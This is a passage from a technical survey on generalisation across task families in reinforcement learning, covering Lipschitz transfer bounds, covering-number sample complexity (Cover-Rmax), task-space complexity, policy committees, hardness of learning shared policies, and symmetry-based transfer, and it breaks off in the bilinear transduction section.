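This argument needs slopes that vary smoothly between tasks, which smooth rewards and transitions don't guarantee. If only the values are Lipschitz, the old action is at most $2Ld$ worse than the new best one. Under strong concavity, an action at distance $x$ from the peak is at least $\mu x^2/2$ worse. Together these give

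$$|a^*_{c'}-a^*_c|\le2\sqrt{Ld/\mu}$$

With $L=\mu=1$, contexts 0.01 apart can have best actions 0.2 apart, and contexts 0.0001 apart can have best actions 0.02 apart. The best action can't jump, but the slope of the bound grows without limit as the distance between contexts approaches zero, like the square root in the first section.

Strong concavity rules out cases like the obstacle example, where the value has a peak on each side and a valley between them. Linear-quadratic control satisfies this condition. Slutzky and colleagues compare how fast the optimal controllers for linear-quadratic control change with and without a safety requirement.

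A weaker condition requires only that, near each of several best actions, the shortfall grow at least quadratically with distance from that action. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) uses this condition to bound how much value a diffusion policy loses by being smooth. Such a policy starts from random noise and steers it step by step towards a good action. If the steering rule has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, neither the average squared distance to the nearest best action nor the loss in value can shrink faster than $1/K$. Because the condition allows several best actions, the best action can still jump from one to another as the task changes.

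### Predicting values or predicting policies

A learner can avoid assuming that the optimal policy varies smoothly by predicting action values and taking the action with the highest prediction. The optimal values are Lipschitz in the context whenever rewards and transitions are. Sodhani and colleagues prove a version of this by treating the context as part of the state, which gives a constant of $1/(1-\gamma)$ under their task distance. The network only has to fit a continuous function, and the policy jumps when the highest-valued action changes. For the vehicle, the predicted value would be low for driving straight on and high for steering to either side, so the learner would pick a side.

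If every predicted value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the chosen action is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, and the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the network fits a training task at distance $\delta$ perfectly and its predictions change across tasks at a rate of at most $\hat L$, then $\varepsilon$ is at most $(\hat L+L)\,\delta$. This guarantee doesn't involve $L_*$, but it is weaker than the one for reusing the policy from that training task. When $\hat L=L$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bounds on the loss are $40L\delta$ and $2L\delta$ respectively.

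When only the rewards vary, Ingebrand and colleagues suggest a value network that computes a vector from the state, action and context, then takes its inner product with the context. As with successor features, the vector can stay constant wherever the optimal policy does and change abruptly where the policy switches. In the grid, the vector for the optimal value from the centre has a single entry, which is 36.9 for positive $c$ and $-36.9$ for negative $c$.

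Finding the action with the highest predicted value is easy with four actions, but with a dozen continuous motor torques it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Values can also be harder to learn than the policy. In the grid, the value changes throughout the range of contexts, while the optimal policy depends only on the sign of $c$. Predicting the policy directly is therefore attractive when actions are continuous and the best one shifts gradually. If the family has a few known jumps, a classifier like those used by Tang and Hauser and by da Silva and colleagues can handle them, but the training set must include enough tasks on each side of every jump.

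## How many training tasks are needed to cover a task space

A policy optimal at one context loses at most $2Ld$ at another context a distance $d$ away, where $L$ is the constant from the simulation lemma. To lose at most $\varepsilon$ on every task in a family, a learner can therefore train on enough source tasks that every context is within $\varepsilon/(2L)$ of one of them.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the other constants are all 1, so that $L=100$ and no value exceeds 10. For a loss of at most 1, every context must be within 0.005 of a source. If the context is a single number between 0 and 1, each source covers an interval of length 0.01, so 100 sources are enough. If the context is three such numbers, and the distance between two contexts is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, each source covers a cube with sides of 0.01, so the learner needs a million sources.

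The covering number $N(r)$ of a set of contexts is the smallest number of balls of radius $r$ that cover it. If the distance between two contexts is their largest difference in any coordinate, a unit cube in $d$ dimensions has a covering number of about $(1/(2r))^d$. Halving the radius then doubles the count in one dimension and multiplies it by 8 in three. Under straight-line distance the balls are round and have to overlap, so more are needed. In three dimensions with $r = 0.005$, the count rises from 1 million to at least 1.9 million, but it still grows at the same rate as $r$ shrinks.

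### Cover-Rmax

These counts assume that the learner can choose its training tasks, but a clinic, for example, can't choose its patients. Modi and colleagues let contexts arrive in any order, including the worst one for the learner, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average reward per step, so an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$ is a tenth of the highest possible value.

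Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, needs to know $L_r$ and $L_p$ in advance. It covers the context space with balls of radius

$$r_0=\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{8HL_p},\ \frac{\varepsilon}{8L_r}\Big)$$

and treats all the tasks in a ball as one MDP. When a context arrives, the learner finds its ball and pools the data from every earlier episode in that ball. It then runs RMax, the optimistic algorithm that Lipschitz RMax extends, on the pooled data. After the episode, it adds the new data to the ball's record.

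Pooling introduces an error, because the data come from slightly different tasks. A difference of $L_p d$ in the transitions changes the average reward by at most $HL_p d$, so at distance $r_0$ the error is at most $\varepsilon/8$, and the reward term adds at most another $\varepsilon/8$. The rest of the error allowance is for estimating probabilities from a limited number of samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of episodes in which the policy is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal is at most of order

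$$\frac{N H^2|S||A|}{\varepsilon^3}\Big(|S|+\ln\frac{N|S||A|}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}\Big)$$

where $N=N(r_0)$. The bound is finite even though the number of tasks is infinite, and apart from the logarithms it is proportional to the number of balls.

For $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $L_r=L_p=1$, the radius is 0.00125. Covering the context space then takes 400 balls if the context is one number between 0 and 1, and 64 million if it is three such numbers. With 10 states, 4 actions, 400 balls and $\delta=0.05$, the formula in the proof requires about 25 million samples of every state–action pair in every ball.

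The true requirement is stricter. The proof assumes that two contexts in the same ball are at most one radius apart, but they can be up to two radii apart. It also shows only that the policies are within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal, instead of $\varepsilon$. Dividing the radius by 4 fixes both problems but multiplies the number of balls by 4 in one dimension and by 64 in three.

### Why smoothness alone can't do better

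A better algorithm might need fewer samples per ball, but Modi and colleagues prove that the total must grow in proportion to the covering number for any algorithm if the only assumption is that tasks vary smoothly. Their proof fills the context space with unrelated learning problems.

Each problem is a small MDP that is hard to learn. The agent starts in one state and moves at random to one of several others, where it picks an action. Every action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on or to a state that gives no reward. Most actions reach the rewarding state with probability $\tfrac12$. One known action reaches it with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon'}{2}$, and one hidden action may reach it with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon'$. Finding the hidden action is like finding a slightly biased coin among fair ones, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon'^2$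 tosses per coin.

The construction places one such MDP at each of many contexts that are at least $8\varepsilon'$ apart, and draws the hidden actions independently. Moving away from one of these contexts, the advantage of its better actions shrinks by half a unit per unit of distance, so it disappears within $2\varepsilon'$. The family therefore satisfies the transition assumption with $L_p=1$, and its rewards don't vary at all. But data from one context reveal nothing about the hidden actions at another, so the learner has to solve every problem from scratch. The expected number of bad episodes is at least of order

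$$\frac{N(\varepsilon_1)\,|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \varepsilon_1=\frac{1280\,e^4H}{H-2}\,\varepsilon$$

In $d$ dimensions, this grows as $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$, while the upper bound for Cover-Rmax grows as $\varepsilon^{-(d+3)}$.

The lower bound describes what happens as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't show that 64 million balls are needed at $\varepsilon=0.1$. For $H=10$, the theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00002, and the spacing $\varepsilon_1$ is about 87,000 times $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, that spacing leaves room for 12 independent problems on the unit interval and 1,728 in the unit cube.

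Fitting one flexible model to all contexts at once doesn't remove the dependence on the covering number of the context space either. *Learning Efficiently Function Approximation for Contextual MDP* (2022) proves guarantees that depend on the fat-shattering dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. For Lipschitz functions, this dimension is roughly proportional to that covering number.

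### A linear family

Modi and colleagues also study a family in which distant tasks do carry information about one another. It has $d$ unknown base MDPs, and each context is a list of $d$ weights that are non-negative and add up to 1:

$$p_c(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_i\,p_i(s'\mid s,a),\qquad r_c(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_i\,r_i(s,a)$$

For example, a patient might respond to treatment as a known mixture of $d$ typical patterns. This family is both linear and smooth, with $L_p=L_r=1$ if the distance between two contexts is the sum of the absolute differences in their weights. Linearity rules out the construction in the lower bound, because a linear family can't have a small bump at one context that leaves all the others unchanged.

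For each state and action, the learner estimates the base MDPs by linear regression, using data from every context. It also checks whether the new context resembles a combination of those it has already seen. If so, it can predict the transitions accurately even when it can't work out each base MDP separately. If not, it marks the action as unknown and explores it, as in RMax. The number of bad episodes is at most of order

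$$\frac{d^2H^4|S||A|}{\varepsilon^5}\log\frac1\delta\,\max\Big\{d^2,\ |S|^2\log^2\frac{d|S||A|}{\delta}\Big\}$$

The linear bound is polynomial in the number of base MDPs, $d$, whereas a covering number is exponential in $d$. Contexts with $d$ weights fill a space of $d-1$ dimensions, so the bound for Cover-Rmax grows as $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$. Both bounds grow as $\varepsilon^{-5}$ at $d=3$, but at $d=10$ the bound for Cover-Rmax grows as $\varepsilon^{-12}$, while the linear bound still grows as $\varepsilon^{-5}$.

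The guarantee holds only if the linear model is correct. Modi and colleagues point out that if the model is only the best available approximation, this kind of regression again needs a number of samples exponential in the dimension. Modi and Tewari (2019), in *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, call the linear assumption restrictive and replace it with a generalised linear one. In one version, a softmax turns weighted sums of the context's entries into transition probabilities. In the linear case, the total shortfall from optimal over $K$ episodes grows as $d|S|H^2\sqrt{|A|K}$, up to logarithms, so the average shortfall per episode is proportional to $d$ and falls as $1/\sqrt K$. In the softmax version, $|S|$ becomes $|S|^3$ and there is a further factor that grows exponentially with the size of the weights and contexts. *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear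 Contextual MDPs* (2024) extends this work to families with infinitely many states as well as contexts.

### Counting tasks by performance

Cover-Rmax uses the same radius everywhere, set by the fastest change in any reward or transition. A task family may need far fewer source tasks if the fastest changes don't affect its policies' returns. *Formalizing Task-Space Complexity for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts source tasks by performance instead.

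Training at the same context can produce different controllers, for example with different random seeds. Let $\Pi(c)$ be the set of controllers that training at $c$ might produce, and $J_{c'}(\pi)$ the performance of controller $\pi$ at context $c'$. The signed divergence from $c$ to $c'$ is the most that any of these controllers loses in the move:

$$\mathrm{div}(c\to c')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi(c)}\big(J_c(\pi)-J_{c'}(\pi)\big)$$

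The divergence from a source task $c$ to a target task is negative if every controller does better on the target than on the source. The tolerance set of $c$ contains every target whose divergence from $c$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The task-space complexity is the smallest number of source tasks whose tolerance sets together cover the task space.

Unlike a distance, the divergence between two tasks can depend on direction. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between A and B, so there are two controllers, one for each choice. In task 1, the reward is 10 for A and 0 for B. In task 2, it is 5 for A and 8 for B. Moving from task 1 to task 2, the controller that picks A loses 5 and the other gains 8, so the divergence is 5. In the opposite direction, the controller that picks B loses 8, so the divergence is 8. With a tolerance of 6, task 1 covers task 2, but task 2 doesn't cover task 1. A symmetric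 distance between the tasks couldn't be used to decide which one to train on. The transfer loss also depends on direction: the best policy for task 1 gets 3 less than the optimum on task 2, while the best policy for task 2 gets 10 less than the optimum on task 1.

A low complexity is useful only if the controllers perform well on their source tasks, because a single controller that performs equally badly on every task covers the whole space. In an extended version of the paper, Cho and colleagues also bound the transfer loss. If the source and target tasks have the same set of controllers, a controller's shortfall on the target, measured against the best controller in the set, is at most its shortfall on the source plus the divergences in both directions.

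#### Smooth models are sufficient but not necessary

If rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the context, the value of a fixed policy changes by at most $Ld$ between two contexts at distance $d$. Every tolerance set then contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon/L$, so a finite number of source tasks is enough. This argument applies to policies that don't take the context as an input.

The converse fails, as the extended paper proves with the square-root family from the first section. At one end of the context range, the unvisited state always leads to one state, and at the other end it always leads to a different one, which is the largest change possible in its transitions. Cover-Rmax can't set a radius for this family because $L_p$ is infinite. But every divergence is zero, so a single source covers the whole family.

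#### Bounds that scale as $\varepsilon^{-d}$

If the divergence grows by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance near every source, each tolerance set contains a ball of radius $\rho=\varepsilon/\ell$. A largest possible set of contexts that are all at least $\rho$ apart covers the space to within $\rho$, because any context at least $\rho$ from all of them could be added to the set. Balls of radius $\rho/2$ around these contexts don't overlap, so the volume of the space limits how many there are.

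For a lower bound, suppose that the divergence also grows by at least $m$ per unit of distance, and that no source covers any context outside its own neighbourhood. Each tolerance set then fits inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon/m$, and the volumes of these balls must add up to at least the volume of the space. For a unit cube with straight-line distance, the two arguments give

$$\frac{1}{v_d}\Big(\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d\ \le\ \text{complexity}\ \le\ \frac{1}{v_d}\Big(\frac{2\ell}{\varepsilon}+2\Big)^d$$

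where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Both bounds grow as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. In one dimension with $\ell=m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, they are 5 and 11, and the true answer is 5. The gap widens quickly if $\ell$ and $m$ differ. If $\ell$ is ten times $m$, the upper bound in three dimensions is more than 8,000 times the lower one.

The lower bound also requires $m$ to be positive, which is a demanding condition. If a controller's performance varies smoothly and falls in one direction, it usually rises in the opposite direction, so its divergence there is negative. For $m$ to be positive at a source inside the space, every direction must therefore have at least one controller in the set that loses performance along it, which takes at least $d+1$ controllers. Training one controller per source gives an upper bound on the number of sources but no lower bound.

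### The mass-spring-damper and CartPole experiments

Finding the smallest set of sources is a set-cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly. The greedy method repeatedly adds the source that covers the most remaining tasks. On a grid of $n$ tasks, it needs at most $\ln n+1$ times as many sources as the smallest set, a factor of about 10 for 10,000 tasks.

Cho and colleagues tested this on two systems. The first was a mass on a spring with a damper. Its context was the spring's stiffness and the damping, on a 100×100 grid. For each source, they made 30 controllers by adding small random errors to the optimal linear controller. The second was CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Its context was the pole length, from 0.25 to 5 metres, and the cart mass, from 0.5 to 10 kilograms, on a 20×20 grid. For each source, they trained five neural-network controllers from different random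 seeds, with the context as an input. The tolerance was 2 units of cost for the spring system and 100 points of balancing time for CartPole.

Evaluating every controller on every task gives the exact tolerance sets on the grid. A method that needs fewer evaluations is to test a sample of nearby tasks, estimate the largest performance loss per unit of distance, and assume that the source covers a ball of the corresponding radius.

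| How the sources were chosen | Spring system (10,000 tasks) | CartPole (400 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact tolerance sets | 4 | 31 |
| Greedy, largest balls that fit (up to a fixed radius) | 40 | 95 |
| Greedy, balls from the exact rate of loss on the grid | 113 | 178 |
| Greedy, balls from the estimated rate | 139 | 229 |
| Random, balls from the estimated rate | 296 | 290 |
| Evenly spaced, balls from the estimated rate | 1,156 | 400 |

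With estimated balls, greedy selection needed 53% fewer controllers than random selection on the spring system and 21% fewer on CartPole. The choice between balls and exact sets made a larger difference. On the spring system, four sources were enough, but the ball method used 139. Most of the excess comes from using balls and a worst-case rate, and only a small part from errors in estimating that rate. The direction with the largest loss determines a ball's radius, so a ball misses most of a long, thin tolerance set. One CartPole source, for example, covered tasks over a wide range of cart masses but a much narrower range of pole lengths.

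The estimated balls were fairly reliable. All 2,780 new contexts tested inside them met the tolerance for the spring system, as did 4,557 of 4,580 for CartPole. The worst of the 23 CartPole failures exceeded the tolerance by 37%. The lower bound on complexity didn't apply to the spring system, because at each of the 139 selected sources all 30 controllers improved in some shared direction.

These figures count the controllers to store and deploy, but the greedy method first trains controllers at every candidate source. For CartPole, that meant 2,000 training runs of a million steps each. To reduce training too, a learner has to choose its sources before training on them, as an earlier method, model-based transfer learning, does.

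### Staying within a fixed factor of optimal

Preiss and Sukhatme (2021), in *Suboptimal coverings for continuous spaces of control tasks*, count the controllers needed to cover a task space under a stricter standard. A controller covers a task if its cost on that task is at most $\alpha$ times the optimal cost, so a uniformly bad controller covers no tasks. This standard requires knowing the optimal cost of every task, which is easy to calculate in linear-quadratic control.

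They prove their theorems for a system with one state, $\dot x=ax+bu$, where $a$ is positive, the cost is the integral of $x^2+u^2$, and the actuator strength $b$ varies between $1/\theta$ and 1. The number of controllers needed grows as $\log\theta$, with matching upper and lower bounds under mild conditions on $a$ and $\alpha$.

The growth is this slow because each controller covers actuator strengths within a certain ratio of each other. For a weak actuator with $a=1$, the cost of the controller $u=-kx$ is within a factor of 2 of optimal as long as $bk$ is between about 1.17 and 6.83, so each controller covers a nearly sixfold range of $b$. By the paper's cost formulas, three controllers are enough for a hundredfold range of actuator strengths, and six are enough for a ten-thousandfold range. If every controller had to cover an interval of the same length, that length would have to be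 short enough for the weakest actuators, and the counts would be about 20 and 2,000. Measuring actuator strength on a logarithmic scale therefore makes the same family much easier to cover.

The same calculation shows that no finite set of controllers is enough if $b$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the required $k$ grows without limit as the actuator gets weaker. Preiss and Sukhatme give the example of a family where $b$ takes every value from $-\theta$ to $\theta$ except zero, as if the actuator's direction could be reversed.

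With $d$ parameters, the natural extension is a grid with logarithmic spacing, which needs on the order of $(\log\theta)^d$ controllers. Preiss and Sukhatme tested this on a linear model of a quadrotor with four parameters, which set the strength of its thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. When each parameter varied tenfold, a grid with four intervals per parameter (256 controllers) kept the cost within a factor of 2 of optimal. The grid was finer than necessary where control was strong, since costs there were at most about 1.4 times optimal. The experiments were too small to show whether the number of controllers must grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In a two-parameter system, some controllers covered two separate regions but failed in between. No method based on balls around a source can exploit this kind of coverage.

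### Covering most tasks with a few policies

All the counts so far require a good policy for every task, however rare. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, fix the number of policies at $K$ and try to cover as large a share of the tasks as possible.

In one example, an agent has five tasks, which are to run at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, each to within 1. If only two policies are allowed, a standard clustering method such as k-means gives 100 its own cluster and puts the other four tasks in a cluster centred on 16, which is too far from all of them. Policies that aim for 11 and 21 instead cover every task except 100.

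Their method, PACMAN, samples tasks from the family, chooses $K$ centres so that as many sampled tasks as possible lie within a fixed distance of a centre, and trains one policy per cluster. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and these are Lipschitz in the task parameters, the $2Ld$ bound shows that a policy trained at a centre is nearly optimal for every task within that distance of it.

The number of sampled tasks that the guarantee requires doesn't depend on the dimension. About 8,300 are enough to estimate, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence, the share of tasks that each centre covers. Sampling a task means only drawing its parameters, which takes far less compute than training on it. But the guarantee is weak, because even if three policies could cover every task, it ensures only that the method's three cover at least 54%. The dimension also limits what any three policies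 can do. If tasks are spread evenly over a unit cube and each policy covers everything within 0.1 in every parameter, three policies cover at most 60% of the tasks in one dimension and 2.4% in three.

Finding good centres is difficult too. Ge and colleagues prove that when there are many parameters, no efficient algorithm can roughly approximate the best position for even a single centre, unless P = NP. Their algorithm with a guarantee takes time exponential in the number of parameters, so for larger problems they use gradient descent, which has no guarantee.

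In experiments with three policies, PACMAN did better than 11 other methods. One test used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 30 tasks for training and 20 others for testing. A language model turned a short description of each task into a vector of 50 numbers, and PACMAN clustered the vectors. After a little further training on new tasks, PACMAN succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 44% for the next best method. In tests without further training, the experimenters scored PACMAN by whichever of its three policies did best on each task, which gives it an advantage over methods with a single policy. Adding policies helped only up to a point, because it left each policy with fewer tasks to train on.

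*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the related problem of how to divide a fixed training budget among several specialised versions of one pretrained policy so that together they cover as many tasks as possible.

### Constants and effective dimension

In all of this work, whether smoothness is useful depends on how fast performance changes and in how many directions. Suppose a context consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, and changing any of them lowers a policy's performance by at most 1 unit per unit of change. To keep the total loss to at most 0.1, a grid of sources can leave each number off by at most about 0.033. That takes 15 values of each number, or 3,375 sources. If changing the second or third number lowers performance by at most 0.01 per unit, one value of each, at the midpoint, is enough, and together they use at most 0.01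 of the tolerance. The first number then needs six values, so six sources cover the space. The family still has three parameters, but its effective dimension falls from three to one. A method that measures distance in the raw parameters and uses the largest constant for all of them still requires 3,375 sources.

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) gives a similar result for agents that adapt to each new task, bounding how far they fall short on average over a family of tasks. The method estimates the distribution of tasks by placing a small smooth bump at every training task, then trains the agent on tasks drawn from the estimate. If the true distribution has a Lipschitz density over $d$ parameters, the bound falls as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, up to logarithms, where $n$ is the number of training tasks. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks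 in one dimension and about 4,000 times as many in ten. A small MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards has 480 parameters if every probability is listed, and the bound is useless in that many dimensions.

If the tasks lie close to a flat subspace of lower dimension $d'$, the learner can find that subspace by principal component analysis and estimate the distribution within it. The exponent then depends on $d'$ instead of $d$, but the bound gains a term for errors in finding the subspace and for variation outside it. This proof requires rewards and transitions to be Lipschitz in the parameters, so that a small error in a task's position changes performance only slightly.

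Rimon and colleagues' experiment used a family of tasks in which the agent has to find a goal on a half-circle. The goal's position has two coordinates but only one degree of freedom. A half-circle isn't flat, so they used a neural-network encoder instead of principal component analysis. They tested agents on 50 new goals. With 10 training tasks, agents failed to generalise whether or not they also trained on tasks from the estimated distribution. With 20 or 30, the extra tasks gave a modest improvement. With 40, agents were already close to optimal without the extra tasks.

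## Similar tasks that are hard to learn together, and tasks far from training

The counts in the previous section allow a different policy for each part of the task space. The goal may instead be a single policy that works in every task. Even when such a policy exists and the tasks are very similar, finding it can take exponentially many trials.

### Weak and strong proximity

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved this for tasks that share their states and actions. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and its total reward is at most 1. For any state and action, the rewards in any two tasks differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the transitions by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation. Sample complexity is the number of queries the learner makes, where a query is one trial of one action in one task. The learner can query any state directly, without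 first having to reach it. It can also draw any number of tasks, and these draws don't count toward the sample complexity.

Under weak proximity, a single policy is within $\alpha$ of optimal in every task, measured from the starting state. Malik and colleagues give the example of a robot whose tasks each have several equally good goals, with one goal location shared by all the tasks. A policy that takes the robot to the shared goal is optimal in every task.

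Strong proximity requires the same policy to be within $\alpha$ of optimal from every state. Suppose the robot has strayed next to a goal that only the current task has, and has too little time left to reach the common goal. The shared policy still heads for the common goal and earns nothing, which weak proximity allows but strong proximity doesn't.

In this setting, the simulation lemma shows that a fixed policy's value differs between two tasks by at most $(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})H$. If this bound is close to zero, the learner can solve any one task and use its policy in all the others. The hard cases begin when $\xi_r+\xi_{tr}$ is around $1/H$, because the differences can then add up to the whole reward of an episode.

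### A hidden path in a tree

The lower bound uses a binary tree with $H$ levels. The agent starts at the root, and each of its two actions leads to a different state on the next level. The level halfway down has $2^{H/2-1}$ states, each with its own subtree.

The same leaf is good in every task, but the learner doesn't know where it is. The path to it gives a total reward of 1 in small equal amounts. Every other subtree also contains exactly one path with a total reward of 1, but the position of that path changes from task to task. All other actions give no reward.

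The learner can easily solve any single task by picking a subtree, searching it for the first reward and following the rewards down. With $H=100$, this takes about 2 million queries in the easiest version that the theorem covers. But the path it finds almost certainly earns no reward in the next task. Within one task, the subtree with the common leaf looks like all the others, so the learner has to check subtree by subtree whether a path that earns reward in one task also earns it in another. There are about 560 trillion subtrees, which makes the tasks hard to learn together even though no reward differs between them by more than 0.034.

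Malik and colleagues say that the number of queries needed with two actions is of order $2^H$. Searching one subtree at a time takes only about $2^{H/2}$ queries times a polynomial, so the construction supports the smaller exponent, but the number of queries is still exponential in the horizon. This bound applies to any algorithm that gets within 1/4 of the best average value. Drawing more tasks doesn't help, since the bound already allows unlimited draws without counting them as queries.

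The same difficulty arises if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by around $1/H$. It also arises when a learner trains to prepare for a new task instead of to find one policy for all the tasks. The learner must make exponentially many queries in training to solve the new task with substantially fewer queries than it would need from scratch.

### When a shared policy is easy to find

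Malik and colleagues also prove a positive result for tasks that satisfy strong proximity and share deterministic transitions. Their algorithm, GenRL, chooses a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step, it draws a batch of tasks, replays the actions chosen so far and tries every possible next action. It scores each action by adding its reward to an estimate of the optimal value of the next state, then keeps the action with the highest average score across the batch.

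This wouldn't work in the tree, because every subtree has a path worth 1 in every task. The average optimal value is therefore 1 for every subtree and doesn't help identify the common leaf. These averages combine values that different policies achieve in different tasks. Under strong proximity, a single policy achieves nearly all of those values, so the average is close to that policy's average value.

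With high probability, GenRL's policy falls short of the best average value by at most $\varepsilon+3\alpha H+3\beta H$, where $\beta$ is the largest error in the value estimates. For $H=100$, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 9 million tasks at each step. The number of tasks grows only polynomially, but the guarantee is fragile because the bound exceeds 1 if the shared policy is just 0.004 short of optimal. The guarantee depends on the tasks agreeing on what to do from every state, and the difference in rewards, $\xi_r$, doesn't appear in the bound. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction to deterministic transitions leaves this result far from practice.

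*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner can find a policy close to the best on average with a number of episodes polynomial in the number of states. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the tree has about $2^H$ states.

The policy with the best average performance across tasks may still do poorly in each one. If half the tasks reward going left and half reward going right, no fixed policy does well in both kinds. The learner then has to experiment in the new task, and past training may not much reduce the experimentation it needs. Ye and colleagues prove that, for some families of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces the total loss by at most a factor of 16 once the learner has spent enough episodes on the new task. Where large losses are unacceptable, they recommend finding a training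 environment close to the target rather than training on a diverse set.

### Why the transfer bound still holds

In this setting, the transfer bound $2Ld$ becomes $2(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})H$. For the tree with $H=100$, the bound is 6.9, which is true but uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. If the rewards differed by at most 0.0005, the bound would be 0.1, and the optimal policy for any one task would be good enough for all of them.

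The two results also differ in that the transfer bound takes the source policy as given, while the lower bound counts the queries needed to find a policy that works on every task. A learner given the path to the common leaf could use it on every task without loss.

### Where the guarantee becomes empty

The transfer bound also becomes empty when the target is too far from the source. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is useless once

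$$d\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2L(1-\gamma)}$$

For $L_r=L_p=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the halved simulation lemma gives $L=55$, and the bound is vacuous for tasks at least 0.091 apart. At $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold falls to 0.0099. Using Lobel and Parr's tighter bound for each of the two changes in value raises the thresholds to 0.154 and 0.019, respectively. If only the rewards differ between tasks, $L$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the threshold is 0.5 for every discount factor.

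Transfer can succeed even when the bound is empty. In the grid from the first section, the policy trained at $c=0.1$ goes right, which is also optimal at $c=1$, so its actual loss is zero. The bound allows a loss of 90, more than the difference of 74 between the best and worst possible returns from the centre.

But the covering lower bound implies that smoothness alone can't guarantee such a result. A guarantee over longer distances needs further structure, as in the linear family, where that lower bound doesn't apply.

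### Symmetry

Some distant tasks are the same problem in different units. Buckingham's Pi theorem states that any physical law can be rewritten in terms of ratios that have no units. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) use it in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* to transfer controllers between machines of different sizes.

For a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $l$ under gravity $g$, the natural unit of torque is $mgl$ and the natural unit of time is $\sqrt{l/g}$. Two pendulums are dynamically similar if they have the same maximum torque, episode length and cost weights when measured in their own natural units. To control pendulum $t$ with a policy trained on pendulum 0, the controller converts the angular velocity to the source's units, looks up the torque and converts it back:

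$$\pi_t(\theta,\dot\theta)=\frac{m_tl_tg_t}{m_0l_0g_0}\;\pi_0\!\left(\theta,\ \dot\theta\sqrt{\frac{l_tg_0}{l_0g_t}}\right)$$

For example, a pendulum of 1 kg and 2 metres with a maximum torque of 8 newton-metres is similar to one of 10 kg and 20 metres with a maximum of 800. To use the smaller pendulum's policy on the larger one, the controller multiplies the observed angular velocity by 3.2 and the resulting torque by 100. If the source policy is optimal, so is the converted one, however much the masses and lengths differ.

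When the target isn't similar to the source, the conversion amounts to a lossless transfer to the nearest pendulum that is similar to the source, followed by ordinary reuse on the target. The $2Ld$ bound then has to cover only the reuse.

Pascoa and colleagues varied the mass and length of a simulated pendulum by up to a factor of ten either way. They also tested a simulation-trained policy on a real pendulum, and halved or doubled the mass and leg length of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The converted policies performed as well on similar systems as on the original. On other systems they weren't always optimal, but they generally did better than unconverted policies. The method needs only one training task, but the user must know every relevant physical quantity in both systems.

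One can also build a symmetry into the learner. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, train a model of the dynamics and a policy on quantities without units. Policies trained on a single pendulum or pole-balancing cart were robust to changes in the context. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) builds symmetry into a network that predicts what happens next. Its predictions then carry over exactly to every orientation, and the behaviour does too if the planner has the same symmetry.

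### Bilinear transduction

Another approach is to learn how answers change from one case to another. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a version called bilinear transduction. Suppose a learner has trained on carts with friction between 0.10 and 0.20 and now faces friction 0.25. It can treat the new case as a known friction of 0.18, the anchor, plus a difference of 0.07. Training included the anchor and also the same difference between other pairs of carts, such as those with friction 0.11 and 0.18, so only the combination is new.

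To make combinations predictable, the method assumes that the answer is an inner product of two vectors, one computed from the difference and one from the anchor:

$$h(x)=\big\langle f(x-x'),\,g(x')\big\rangle$$

The answers form a table with a row for each anchor and a column for each difference. If the vectors have $p$ entries, the table has rank at most $p$. In a table of rank 1, all rows are multiples of a single row, so if the first row is 2, 4 and the second begins with 3, the second row's other entry must be 6.

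The guarantee has three conditions:

- The training data must cover all the blocks of the table except the one to be filled in.
- The true answers must have the bilinear form.
- The vectors in the fully observed block must vary in all $p$ directions.

If training error is small enough, the expected squared error on new cases is at most the training error times

$$\kappa^2\Big(1+64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\Big)$$

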